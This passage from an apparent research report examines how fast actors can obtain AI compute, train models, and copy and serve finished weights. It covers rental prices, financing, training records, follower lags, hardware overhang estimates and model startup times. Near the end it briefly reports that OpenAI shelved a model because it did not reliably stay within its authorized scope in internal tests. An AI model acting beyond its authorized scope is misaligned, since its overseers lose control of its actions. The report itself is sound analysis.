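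These terms make a short project much more expensive. At $2.40 an hour each, a thousand H100s cost about $3.5 million for two months. If the owner insists on two years, the contract costs about $42 million, and a 30% deposit is almost $13 million. The buyer can try to resell the time it doesn't need, but it has to raise the deposit first.

Prices have risen as well, although estimates vary with the product and period. In April 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the price of renting Nvidia chips had risen about 48% "in recent months". In May, Epoch AI put the increase that year at around 30%. By October, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. H100s were several years old by then and would normally have become cheaper, so the increase probably reflects a severe shortage.

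Some buyers can't find a suitable contract at a price they are willing to pay. In 2025, a startup backed by the investment firm Y Combinator couldn't find a two-month contract for 120 GPUs. Y Combinator set up its own cluster for its startups the following July. Other investors now reserve chips for the companies they fund or guarantee those companies' contracts, so a startup with the right backers may wait much less than an equally rich one without them.

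A signed contract doesn't guarantee delivery either. A partner had committed money and compute to Arcee, a startup that develops open models, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data center was late. Other startups have turned to suppliers with poor security or unreliable equipment. SF Compute, which inspects data centers and rents out their capacity, found one promising set of AI servers in what looked like a converted chicken coop.

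Some of the compute under contract is spare. Companies that fear a shortage sign up for more than they need, and startups whose products fail to attract users resell their leftover time. A patient buyer with flexible requirements could buy this spare compute, but few of the lots would be large enough for a frontier training run. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate that buyers spending less than $30 million face almost no wait now looks too optimistic, at least for anyone who needs a whole cluster on a fixed date for a short time.

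### Was money the limit?

Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in American data centers, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with this plan, $34.5 billion for chips and $15.2 billion for buildings. Anthropic did not borrow most of this itself.

Anthropic promised to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments gradually repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the investors have a claim on the systems. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs and profits when more of them sell, has agreed to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

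Broadcom's support made the borrowing cheaper. The largest part of the debt, $24 billion backed by Broadcom, pays 5.75% interest, while investors demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without that backing. Epoch AI notes that the difference overstates the value of the guarantee, because the holders of the cheaper debt also get repaid first.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. At each of the five sites, a project company borrowed the money before construction began and will repay it from the rent that Fluidstack, a cloud company, pays for the finished space. Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack fails to pay. Lenders still charged 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner, perhaps because construction could run late.

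Epoch AI concludes that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute growth. The chip loan's schedule supports this. Investors have committed the full $34.5 billion but will release it in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion paid out by summer 2027. Anthropic had arranged the money long before anyone could deliver the hardware. It has told investors that customer demand consistently exceeds its available compute. Its stock market listing in November 2026 raised about $81.3 billion, more than the $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September.

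This evidence comes from a company whose revenue was rising very quickly and whose suppliers had their own reasons to help. Lenders would probably treat an unknown newcomer more like the startups that have to find guarantors. A very rich company or a government could pay without borrowing, but it would face the same shortage of chips and powered buildings as Anthropic.

Money could also become a tighter limit later, even for Anthropic. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Another $213.8 billion of its planned spending is for arrangements that one side can end or that depend on a supplier getting financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to spend only $4.3 billion of that by the end of September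 2027.

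## Training records and follower lags: from compute to a working model

An actor with a working cluster still has to produce a model, unless it can get one that somebody else has trained. Beam, the first open-weight model from the American startup Reflection AI, offers an unusually detailed record of how long this takes. (Open-weight means that anyone can download the weights.) Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives these running times:

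| Stage | What the model learns | Nvidia GB300 chips | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | To predict text | 6,144 | 21.9 days |
| Midtraining | To handle very long documents and more specialized material | – | 3.9 days |
| Reinforcement learning | To carry out tasks, by attempting them and receiving scores | about 10,500 | about 28 days |

Together these stages took about 54 days. Reinforcement learning used more than twice as much chip time as pretraining.

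Beam is small by frontier standards. For each token (a word or piece of a word), it uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/150 of the estimate for Grok 4. At the same pace on the same chips, a run the size of Grok 4's would have taken about nine years.

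### Before the main run

A developer first has to find the faulty parts in its cluster. Reflection tested every server for two to two and a half hours when it was new or came back from repair, and also tested whole racks. A developer can test many servers at once, so this step can be short if most of the hardware works. It must have been short during xAI's 19-day start-up at Colossus 1.

New chips also need software that gives correct results. When Reflection moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, it found an error in the open-source software for attention, the calculation a model uses to relate words to one another. Reflection changed its model's dimensions to ones the software handled correctly, which let its experiments resume sooner.

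The trial runs are harder to hurry. Reflection tested each proposed change to the model or the data on a ladder of smaller models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. For each change it calculated

compute efficiency = compute the old recipe would need for the same result / compute the new recipe used

The result here is how well the model predicts unseen text. An efficiency of 1.2 means the old recipe would need 20% more compute to do as well. Reflection treated differences of less than 5% as noise. It sometimes combined many promising changes in a larger trial, because changes that help separately can interfere with each other.

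Preparing the training text is a separate project, and an actor could do much of it while waiting for its main cluster. Reflection cut 245 billion web pages to 97 billion documents by removing exact duplicates. It then built separate filters for mathematics, programming and science, because standard filters would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens it eventually chose from web pages in those fields.

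A developer that is short of time has to shorten some steps or start them before everything is ready. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcee, the startup that lost a compute deal when its partner's data center was late, trained a 400-billion-parameter model. Arcee trained two smaller models as rehearsals, but its first attempts at the large one were still unstable. The full multilingual text was not ready when the team finalized the model's vocabulary, so the vocabulary suits some languages less well. According to The Decoder, Arcee also cut short the later training in tool use and multi-step tasks because it had limited time on the cluster.

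### How long the main run takes

Beam's pretraining run failed and recovered 103 times, or almost five times a day. After a typical failure, the job took about 10 minutes to resume and most of another hour to get back to nearly full speed. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection made fixes that raised the share of time spent on useful work from 73% to 92%. At 92% throughout, the run would have taken about 18 days, so the earlier inefficiency added only about four days.

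Beam lost more time to low utilization. Its chips averaged about 13% of their maximum speed over the 21.9 days, compared with the 35% assumed for Grok 4's 165-day run. At 35%, Beam's pretraining would have taken eight days. Part of the gap probably comes from the model's design, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks and so requires moving a lot of data between chips.

Frontier runs take much longer. In Epoch AI's analysis of 38 language models that were among the five largest at release, training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch expects this growth to stop once runs last about 8.6 months (90% interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, that would happen around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. The trend implies that a frontier run in late 2026 would take roughly seven and a half months.

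The limit comes from a trade-off between starting early and starting with better equipment. Suppose a developer has to finish by a certain date, and chips and training methods together improve by a factor of *g* each year. If the run lasts *L* years, the developer gets an amount of effective training proportional to *L* × *g*^(−*L*), which is largest when

*L* = 1 / ln(*g*)

Epoch AI estimates that each year methods improve threefold and the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35. This makes *g* about 4.05 and the best length for a training run 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier version of the calculation and gave an upper limit of 14 to 15 months.

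An actor whose chips arrive in batches can start training before the last batch is delivered. Epoch AI thinks developers can add chips mid-run if they put in the engineering work. Reflection did something similar during reinforcement learning. It several times changed the number of chips that updated the model, and lost no progress when it did.

Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the announcement of a model. Developers use some of this time for safety tests. Reflection announced Beam on October 5, 2026, while still running final tests, and published the weights 11 days later. An actor that wanted a model only for its own use could avoid much of this delay.

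### How long xAI, Meta and Reflection took

| Developer | Count starts | Model released | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Colossus 1 has 100,000 chips, September 2, 2024 | Grok 3, February 2025 | 5½ months |
| Meta | New AI laboratory, end of June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 months |
| Reflection | Already has a cluster, October 2025 | Beam, October 16, 2026 | 12 months |
| Reflection | Rents chips at Colossus 2, June 22, 2026 | Beam, October 16, 2026 | just under 4 months |

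xAI had built models before Grok 3, so it already had staff, data and a training recipe. It mainly lacked the cluster. According to Epoch AI, xAI first tried to train Grok 3 on Oracle's cloud, then decided that it could move faster with its own chips. The whole project took about ten months from the first visible work at Colossus 1.

Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs after its Llama 4 models had fallen behind, and by the end of 2025 the lab was using about a million H100-equivalents. A lack of compute is therefore unlikely to explain the nine months before Muse Spark. Meta probably spent that time assembling a new team, developing a new recipe and training the model.

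Reflection's time depends on which start date is used. In August, the forecaster at FutureSearch expected Reflection's flagship model in January 2027, partly because the Colossus 2 chips had only become available in June and nobody could fit a frontier pretraining run and the later training into a quarter. Beam's final runs took 54 days, so they would have fit. But Reflection had already started work by June. Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026) reported at the time that the company was "still training its models", so some of the work may have begun on other chips.

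In October 2025, Reflection AI announced that it had built a platform for training very large models. Exame's *Reflection AI levanta US$ 2 bilhões para desafiar a China* (2025) reported that month that the company had secured a cluster and planned its first release for early 2026. The release took another year, missing the target by more than six months.

One reason was that Reflection changed its plan. It began with coding agents, programs that do programming work on their own. Its co-founder Ioannis Antonoglou told Turing Post (2026) that reinforcement learning at the frontier requires a very strong base model, and that no Western developer offered an open one. Reflection therefore had to build one. It also had to hire more people. FutureSearch reports that Reflection's staff grew from about 60 in the fall of 2025 to about 230 by July 2026. An ordinary newcomer would probably need longer,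 since both of Reflection's founders had worked on Google's Gemini models and the company had raised billions of dollars.

Even then, Beam did not reach the frontier. It scored 30 on an index of model ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put it tenth among open-weight models. The leader, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* reports that Reflection considers Beam competitive with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On a test of command-line work reported in Help Net Security's *Reflection’s Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), Beam's score of 80.1 was close to GLM-5.2's 81.0, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 90.6.

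### How far followers trail

Follower lag is the time between the release of a leading model and the release of a comparable model from another developer. To measure it, researchers usually take the follower's test score, find the first leading model that scored at least as high, and subtract the release dates.

Epoch AI measures the lag between open-weight and leading models with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. It first found that the best open-weight models were an average of three months behind the best models overall, in data up to October 2025. It estimates that they have lagged closed models, whose weights are not public, by four months since January 2026. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

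The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks only.

These figures can make followers look closer than they are. Developers can tune their models to well-known public tests, and a leading developer may have a better model that it hasn't released. Matching an earlier model's score is also a poor measure of the distance to the current frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Both scored about 51 on that month's version of the Artificial Analysis index, but the best closed model, Claude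 Fable 5, scored 60.

The averages also describe only the best follower at each moment. Beam came out almost four months after GLM-5.2, so if it is as good as GLM-5.2, it is about seven months behind GPT-5.4. Its low score on the Artificial Analysis index suggests that the lag is longer.

The lag between a leader's release and a follower's can be much shorter than the time needed to build a model, because the follower was already at work by then. If two developers each need 18 months to build a model and one starts four months after the other, the lag is four months. A newcomer that starts on the day of the leader's release may still need most of the 18 months, plus any wait for chips and power. The lag is therefore more useful for estimating how soon a new capability will spread among organizations that already train large models than for estimating how long a newcomer would take to catch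 up.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. A developer without access to the teacher's weights can send the teacher many questions and train the student on the answers. This can replace some of the examples that human experts would otherwise write, and some of the trial and error in reinforcement learning.

A developer that has the weights can learn more from each answer. At every step, the teacher calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, which has almost 152,000 tokens in Beam's case. The written answer reveals only the token it chose. Reflection used the full probabilities to combine several specialized versions of Beam into one model. The student wrote an answer, and training reduced the difference between its probabilities and the teacher's at each step:

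difference = Σ *p*(student) × ln(*p*(student) / *p*(teacher))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the student gives two words 50% each while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%, the difference is about 0.51. The difference is zero when the probabilities match. A student trained only on written answers would need many examples to learn that the teacher produces the first word nine times out of ten.

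Distillation mainly shortens the later stages of training. The student model usually still needs a pretrained base, and a company that sells access to the teacher model can hide that model's reasoning or block customers who seem to be copying it. The teacher must also exist first, so distillation helps followers more than leaders.

It is hard to tell how many months distillation saves, because the measured lags already include the effect of any copying by followers. A short lag also doesn't prove that a follower copied. Arcee included model-written text in its training data, while Microsoft AI (2026) used none to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove it from the material it had collected.

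### Waiting for better methods

Algorithmic progress is the improvement in training methods that reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Epoch AI's estimate of a threefold reduction each year is uncertain, with a range of two- to sixfold. An actor with too few chips can wait for the requirement to fall. If it has a fifth of the compute it needs, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the shortfall disappears after

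months = 12 × ln(5) / ln(*r*)

This gives about 18 months at threefold progress, 11 months at sixfold, and 28 months at twofold, the low end of the range.

The actor then has to train the model. Suppose it has 20,000 H100s and wants to match Grok 4, which would take 100,000 H100s about 165 days to train. If it started immediately with today's methods, it would need about 27 months. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, it will drop about fivefold in 18 months, so the actor could wait that long, train for 165 days, and finish after 23 months. The fastest plan at that rate is to wait about ten months and train for about eleven, for a total of 21 months. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, the fastest plan takes about 16 months.

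These calculations assume that the actor learns of new methods as soon as someone invents them, but developers keep many of them secret. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, the AI company Magic claims a more than tenfold gain in efficiency, based on comparisons with open-weight models. If that is right, an outsider who knows only the published methods could need ten times as much compute for the same result.

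Magic also estimates that Muse Spark's training was 3.3 times as efficient as that of Kimi K2, a Chinese model released about nine months earlier. That corresponds to roughly fivefold progress a year, within Epoch AI's range. But the models come from different companies, so the gap may be partly due to Meta having had better methods all along. Magic also has an interest in showing that large gains are possible.

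Waiting helps an actor that needs a particular capability much more than one that wants to keep up with the leaders, because the leaders benefit from better methods too. If the leaders' training compute also grew fivefold a year, an actor that bought no more chips would go from a fivefold shortfall to about a 56-fold one in 18 months.

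## Copying and serving a finished model: theory and measurement

An actor that holds a finished model's weights can skip the months of training. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, so a developer pays for training once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Training takes far more computation than running one copy, so the cluster that trained the model should be able to run a very large number of copies once training ends, without any new chips, buildings or power.

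If this argument holds, software adds almost no delay to a large deployment, and anyone with one working model and enough chips could have thousands of copies running within days.

### The hardware overhang

The argument predates today's language models. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a forecast by several AI researchers that human-level AI would arrive before 2060. The researchers reasoned that computers would cheaply exceed the human brain's processing power within a few decades, and that the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades.

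Sandberg thought the second step was weak. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary he posted the day after their talk, he pointed out that computers had become a billion times more powerful since 1970 without an equally radical improvement in AI. If software was the hard part, chips would keep improving while researchers worked on it. Once they succeeded, they would have far more hardware than one copy of the AI needed and could immediately run many copies, or faster ones. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang.

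If hardware was instead the hard part, he expected the first human-level AI to need about as large a computer as its makers could afford, leaving little hardware to run copies. Further growth would have to wait for more chips.

Modern AI doesn't fully fit either case. A developer may need the largest cluster it can afford to train a model, but only a small part of that cluster to run one copy. So there can be surplus hardware on the day training ends, even if hardware was the obstacle all along.

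Holden Karnofsky put numbers on this in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined that an AI able to do roughly the same intellectual work as a person would appear around 2036. Training it would take 10^30 FLOP, and running it would take 10^14 FLOP per second:

running time = 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each with the same amount of computation that training took. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money and rent more hardware, which could soon bring their number into the billions.

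His training run is about 2,000 times as large as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If the run were the size of Grok 4's and the running cost stayed the same, the developer could run about 160,000 copies for a year. Renting more hardware can also be much harder than he assumed. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman points out that people can copy software freely but have to pay for every additional piece of hardware.

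### Counting the copies

The number of copies that a training cluster can run follows from two standard approximations. Let *N* be the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, a model does one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, or about 2*N* operations. In training, the cluster also has to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again:

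training = 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP

running = 2 × *N* FLOP per token

Dividing the first by the second gives 3*D*. If the chips achieve the same utilization in both tasks, the cluster can process three times as many tokens as there were in the training data in the time that training took. The size of the model makes no difference, because a larger model costs proportionally more to train and to run. The number of copies is then

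copies = 3*D* / (training time in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens for 90 days. The cluster that trained it can then process 90 trillion tokens in another 90 days, or about 11.6 million a second. That is enough to run about 230,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each, or 23,000 if utilization is a tenth as high.

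This is a modest training run by current standards, about 1/28 of Grok 4's. At 35% utilization it needs only about 6,600 H100s.

In this calculation, a "copy" is one stream of work, such as a conversation or an agent, and many streams share each set of weights. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that developers often train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while a running instance needs only a few dozen. With 32 chips per instance, the example cluster would hold about 200 sets of weights, and each set would have to serve more than 1,100 streams at once to reach 230,000 copies.

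The same formula explains why Karnofsky's number is so much larger. At 50 tokens a second, his figure for running compute corresponds to a model with a trillion active parameters. Training such a model with 10^30 FLOP would take about 170 quadrillion tokens, more than 5,000 times as many as in the example.

### Memory, long contexts and slow answers

Chips usually achieve lower utilization when generating text than when training. A training cluster can process all the tokens of a text at once, but a model generating text must finish each token before starting the next, and the chips must read the weights from memory again for each one. An H100 can do about 300 arithmetic operations at 16-bit precision in the time it takes to read one byte. A weight stored in two bytes needs only two operations per token, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory unless about 300 streams of text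 share each read of the weights.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes a utilization of 5 to 30% for inference. If training utilization is 35%, that would leave about 33,000 to 200,000 copies in the example. Assuming that inference gets a tenth of the training utilization, or 3.5%, is therefore slightly pessimistic.

Long conversations and documents also take up memory, because the model stores intermediate results for every token in a stream to avoid recalculating them. This store, the KV cache, can be much larger than the weights. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that a model with 7 billion parameters needed 190 to 760 gigabytes of cache to handle a recorded pattern of real requests. Its weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Many newer models store less per token, but people give them much longer texts.

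The 6,600 H100s in the example have about 530 terabytes of memory. Even if the weights took up none of it, each of 230,000 copies would have only 2.3 gigabytes. If we assume for illustration that the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token, each copy could hold about 23,000 tokens. An agent that works on a large program for hours can easily need more. Each of 23,000 copies could hold about 230,000 tokens, so 23,000 is a more realistic count for this kind of work.

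A copy is also not equivalent to a human worker, since many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour. At 50 tokens a second, each task would take 33 minutes to 5.5 hours. Working around the clock, 23,000 copies would do the work of 12,500 to 125,000 people working eight hours a day, but only on tasks the model can do.

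Epoch AI did a similar calculation for OpenAI's real fleet in 2025. It estimated that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s for inference and processed about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so OpenAI's output would equal that of 80 million people. The method based on software tasks gives 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million.

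The 19 trillion tokens provide a check on the derivation. At 50 tokens a second, they amount to about 4.4 million streams, or nine per H100-equivalent. The example has 35 streams per chip at full utilization and 3.5 at 10% utilization. OpenAI's fleet was therefore closer to the lower figure, although GPT-5's size is not publicly known.

### Chips that copies can't have

A developer that used its whole training cluster to run copies of a finished model would have none of it left to train the next one. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference in 2025, and Anthropic spent a smaller share of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026.

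AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, makes a similar division. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies on only 6% of its compute, while 35% went to research experiments and 20% to generating training data. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person. The prediction depends on large efficiency gains before then.

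Other writers have made very different estimates. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects the resources used for training could run millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed, based on projected cluster sizes for about 2027. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* starts with only 30,000 expert-level AIs at 30 times human speed.

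| Estimate | Copies | Speed of each | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | several hundred million | about human | As much as training took, spread over a year |
| Amodei | millions | 10–100 times human | The resources used for training, about 2027 |
| AI 2027 | 1 million | 50 times human | 6% of a leading company's, late 2027 |
| *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | 30,000 | 30 times human | – |

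Adjusted for speed, AI 2027's count is equivalent to 50 million people and the forum essay's to 900,000. The gap comes from different guesses about future models and chips, and none of these estimates is a measurement.

More copies also don't speed up every kind of work in proportion. Two support teams can answer twice as many customers as one, but two research teams may make the same discovery. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that additional researchers help only if they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Sandberg made much the same point in 2010, doubting that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten.

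A developer can make each copy cheaper by spending more on training. For instance, it can train a smaller model on more data, or distill a large model into a smaller one. Epoch AI describes the relationship as

output ∝ *I* × *T*^*c*

where *I* is the compute for running the model, *T* is the compute for training it, and *c* is about 1, though very uncertain. At that value, doubling both produces four times the output, because the developer runs twice as much computation on a model that gets twice as much done with it. This works only within limits, typically a few factors of ten. It can also lengthen the wait, since on the same cluster twice the training takes twice as long.

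### Moving the file

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it over a link of 10 gigabits a second takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Copying takes more than two hours at 1 gigabit a second, and 20 seconds over the 400-gigabit networks inside modern AI data centers.

Sending the model to many groups of chips takes hardly any longer, because each group can pass on the first part of the file while it receives the next. If the file travels in blocks along a chain of machines, the total time is

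time = (blocks + machines − 1) × time per block

With 1,000 blocks and 200 machines, this is only 20% longer than a single transfer, so 24 seconds instead of 20.

Real transfers can be slower than the network allows. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, the training chips sent about 260 gigabytes of updated weights to six running copies of the model after every step. The network could have delivered the data in about 0.7 seconds, but each update took 15 to 18 seconds. Most of that time went into gathering the weights from the training chips, rearranging them into the format the inference software used, and loading them.

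Better software can remove much of this overhead. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the search company Perplexity that updates a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. Each training chip writes its share of the weights directly into the memory of the inference chips, so the data doesn't have to pass through a single machine. The system also prepares one part of the weights while it sends another. The paper reports that existing training frameworks took more than 100 times as long.

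### Starting the model

Once the file has arrived, the server has to start its software, load the weights onto the chips and prepare the programs that run the model, a process called a cold start. *InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that cold starts took about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with about 70 billion, and 300 seconds for those with more than 400 billion.

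Slow storage can affect a model's startup time more than the model's size does. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a model with 8 billion parameters took 201 seconds to start from a shared network drive and 138 seconds from local storage. It took 11 seconds when the weights were still in the server's main memory from an earlier start.

Much of the delay comes from ordinary software that runs steps one after another. In a test by Yuan and colleagues, a 235-billion-parameter model took 236 seconds to start, including 162 seconds to load the weights. Their storage system could have delivered the weights, at two bytes per parameter, in about nine seconds. InstantInfer starts several processes at once and reads the weights in large chunks instead of thousands of small pieces, which made cold starts up to 7.2 times as fast. The advantage shrank when eight small models started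 on one server, because they competed for the same processors and memory.

Zhang and colleagues' BlitzScale system avoids storage altogether by keeping at least one copy of every model in the memory of some machine in the cluster. When requests surge, chips that already run the model send its weights to spare chips over the fast network between them. A model consists of layers that run in sequence, and the new chips start computing with the first layers before the rest arrive. BlitzScale brought six instances of a 24-billion-parameter model into full operation in 1.2 seconds, compared with about two seconds when each server loaded the weights from its own main memory.

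*λScale* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, which cuts the model into blocks and sends them to several servers. The servers exchange blocks until each has the full set. In the meantime, servers that between them hold every block can run the model together. A 13-billion-parameter model reached eight servers in less than a second.

| Model | Where the weights start | Time | Measured by |
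|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Network drive | 201 seconds | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| 8 billion | Server's main memory | 11 seconds | *Inference for Reasoning Models* |
| About 70 billion | Storage | about 160 seconds | Yuan and colleagues |
| More than 400 billion | Storage | about 300 seconds | Yuan and colleagues |
| 24 billion, six instances | Chips already running it | 1.2 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
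| 13 billion, eight servers | Another server | under 1 second | Yu and colleagues |

The fastest results come from small tests. Zhang and colleagues used clusters of 32 and 16 GPUs and models of up to 72 billion parameters, and they assumed that the basic software was already running on the spare chips. A trillion-parameter model on thousands of chips would probably present additional problems.

The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes two more systems that shorten cold starts: FlashServe, which starts models up to 49 times as fast as loading them from Amazon's standard cloud storage, and HydraServe, which fetches parts of a model onto several servers in parallel. These gains matter to a company that serves many models and has to react to a surge in demand within seconds. An actor that has waited months for chips gains little if a copy starts in one second instead of five minutes.

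### What a large service still needs

The weights are useful only with software that suits the chips. Porting a model to different hardware can take a lot of work, although Salamon (2011) wrote that software minds "could be ported to any available hardware". Even servers that use the same Nvidia chips may have different network cards. Licker and colleagues found that one widely used program for spreading a model across many chips worked only with Nvidia's network cards, while another ran very slowly on Amazon's. Nvidia's cards can deliver messages in order but Amazon's don't, so Licker and colleagues had to write software that didn't depend on the order. Moving to another company's AI chips takes more work, because engineers also have to rewrite and test the programs that perform the model's calculations.

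The operator must also distribute requests among the copies. Demand can change faster than people can react. Zhang and colleagues cite a service where requests rose fivefold within two seconds, and Yu and colleagues show two services where requests rose more than tenfold within a few minutes. For each request, the software has to find a group of chips with enough free memory, preferably one that already holds the earlier part of the conversation in its cache. If all groups are full, the operator has to use spare chips or take some from another model.

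Each new site also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. A developer can encrypt the file during the transfer, but the chips need an unencrypted copy to run the model. A careful developer will therefore check who has access to the building, the servers and the network before sending the weights. These checks could take much longer than the transfer, although a developer in a hurry could skip them.

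Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs). The servers in Yuan and colleagues' tests had 192 CPU threads for every eight GPUs. At that ratio, the cluster in the example would have about 160,000 threads, which is about seven per copy if it runs 23,000 copies but less than one per copy if it runs 230,000. A developer that wanted to run many busy agents might have to buy more CPUs and wait months for them.

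### How soon others could use a finished model

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, its reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. Microsoft announced on January 29 that customers could use it on its Azure cloud, and Amazon followed a day later. At first, Amazon's customers had to choose and pay for the servers that ran the model. On March 10, seven weeks after the release, Amazon began offering a version that it ran itself and charged for by the token.

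Hardly any of this delay came from copying. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and at one byte each, a 10-gigabit-per-second link could transfer them in about nine minutes. The companies also had to decide whether to offer the model, and Microsoft said it had tested R1 for safety first. Adapting the software was probably easier than usual because R1 has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, which had come out less than a month earlier.

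A developer may also hold back a model that it could already serve. As a small example, Reflection AI spent 11 days on final tests of Beam. Beam's weights take up about a terabyte at two bytes per parameter, so copying them would have taken only minutes.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, in stages. On August 7, 2026, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in its safety rules, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On September 3 it gave access to a limited set of organizations and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and cloud customers within days. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI may still have been training Astra for part of August, so the nearly four weeks between the two dates may not all have been a deliberate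 delay of a finished model.

OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Nothing in the report suggested that OpenAI lacked the chips or software to serve the model.

A delay of this kind can end much faster than a shortage of hardware, because the developer only has to change its mind. The delay also doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally. Public release dates are therefore a poor guide to when a developer, or a government working with it, first has a capability.

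### Why demand can still exceed the chips

An actor that has the weights, suitable software and running chips can get a working model by copying in minutes or hours, rather than months. Porting the model or preparing a public service may add days or weeks. Each copy uses a share of the chips, so the hardware still limits how many users the actor can serve.

Demand can grow faster than hardware. According to Epoch AI, daily ChatGPT messages rose from 451 million to 2.6 billion in the year to June 2025, a 5.8-fold increase. OpenAI's power capacity was growing only about threefold a year. More efficient chips and models can close part of the gap, but long reasoning and agents use more tokens per request. In the example, a service with 10 million subscribers and 23,000 copies could give only about one subscriber in 430 an agent that runs continuously.

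DeepSeek ran short of servers soon after it released R1. In February 2025 this led it to stop selling new credit for its paid developer service for almost three weeks, even though anyone could download the model for free. Anthropic had the same kind of shortage in spring 2026, when it had a finished model but too few chips to run it.

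## Forecasts, national crash programs and treaty breakout times

Longer lead times for hardware could slow the growth of AI compute even if developers' budgets keep rising. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

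The idea of a trillion-dollar cluster is a little older. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used it in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he estimated that a cluster 10,000 times as powerful as GPT-4's would cost about $1 trillion if computation per dollar grew by 35% a year.

### How a few months become several years

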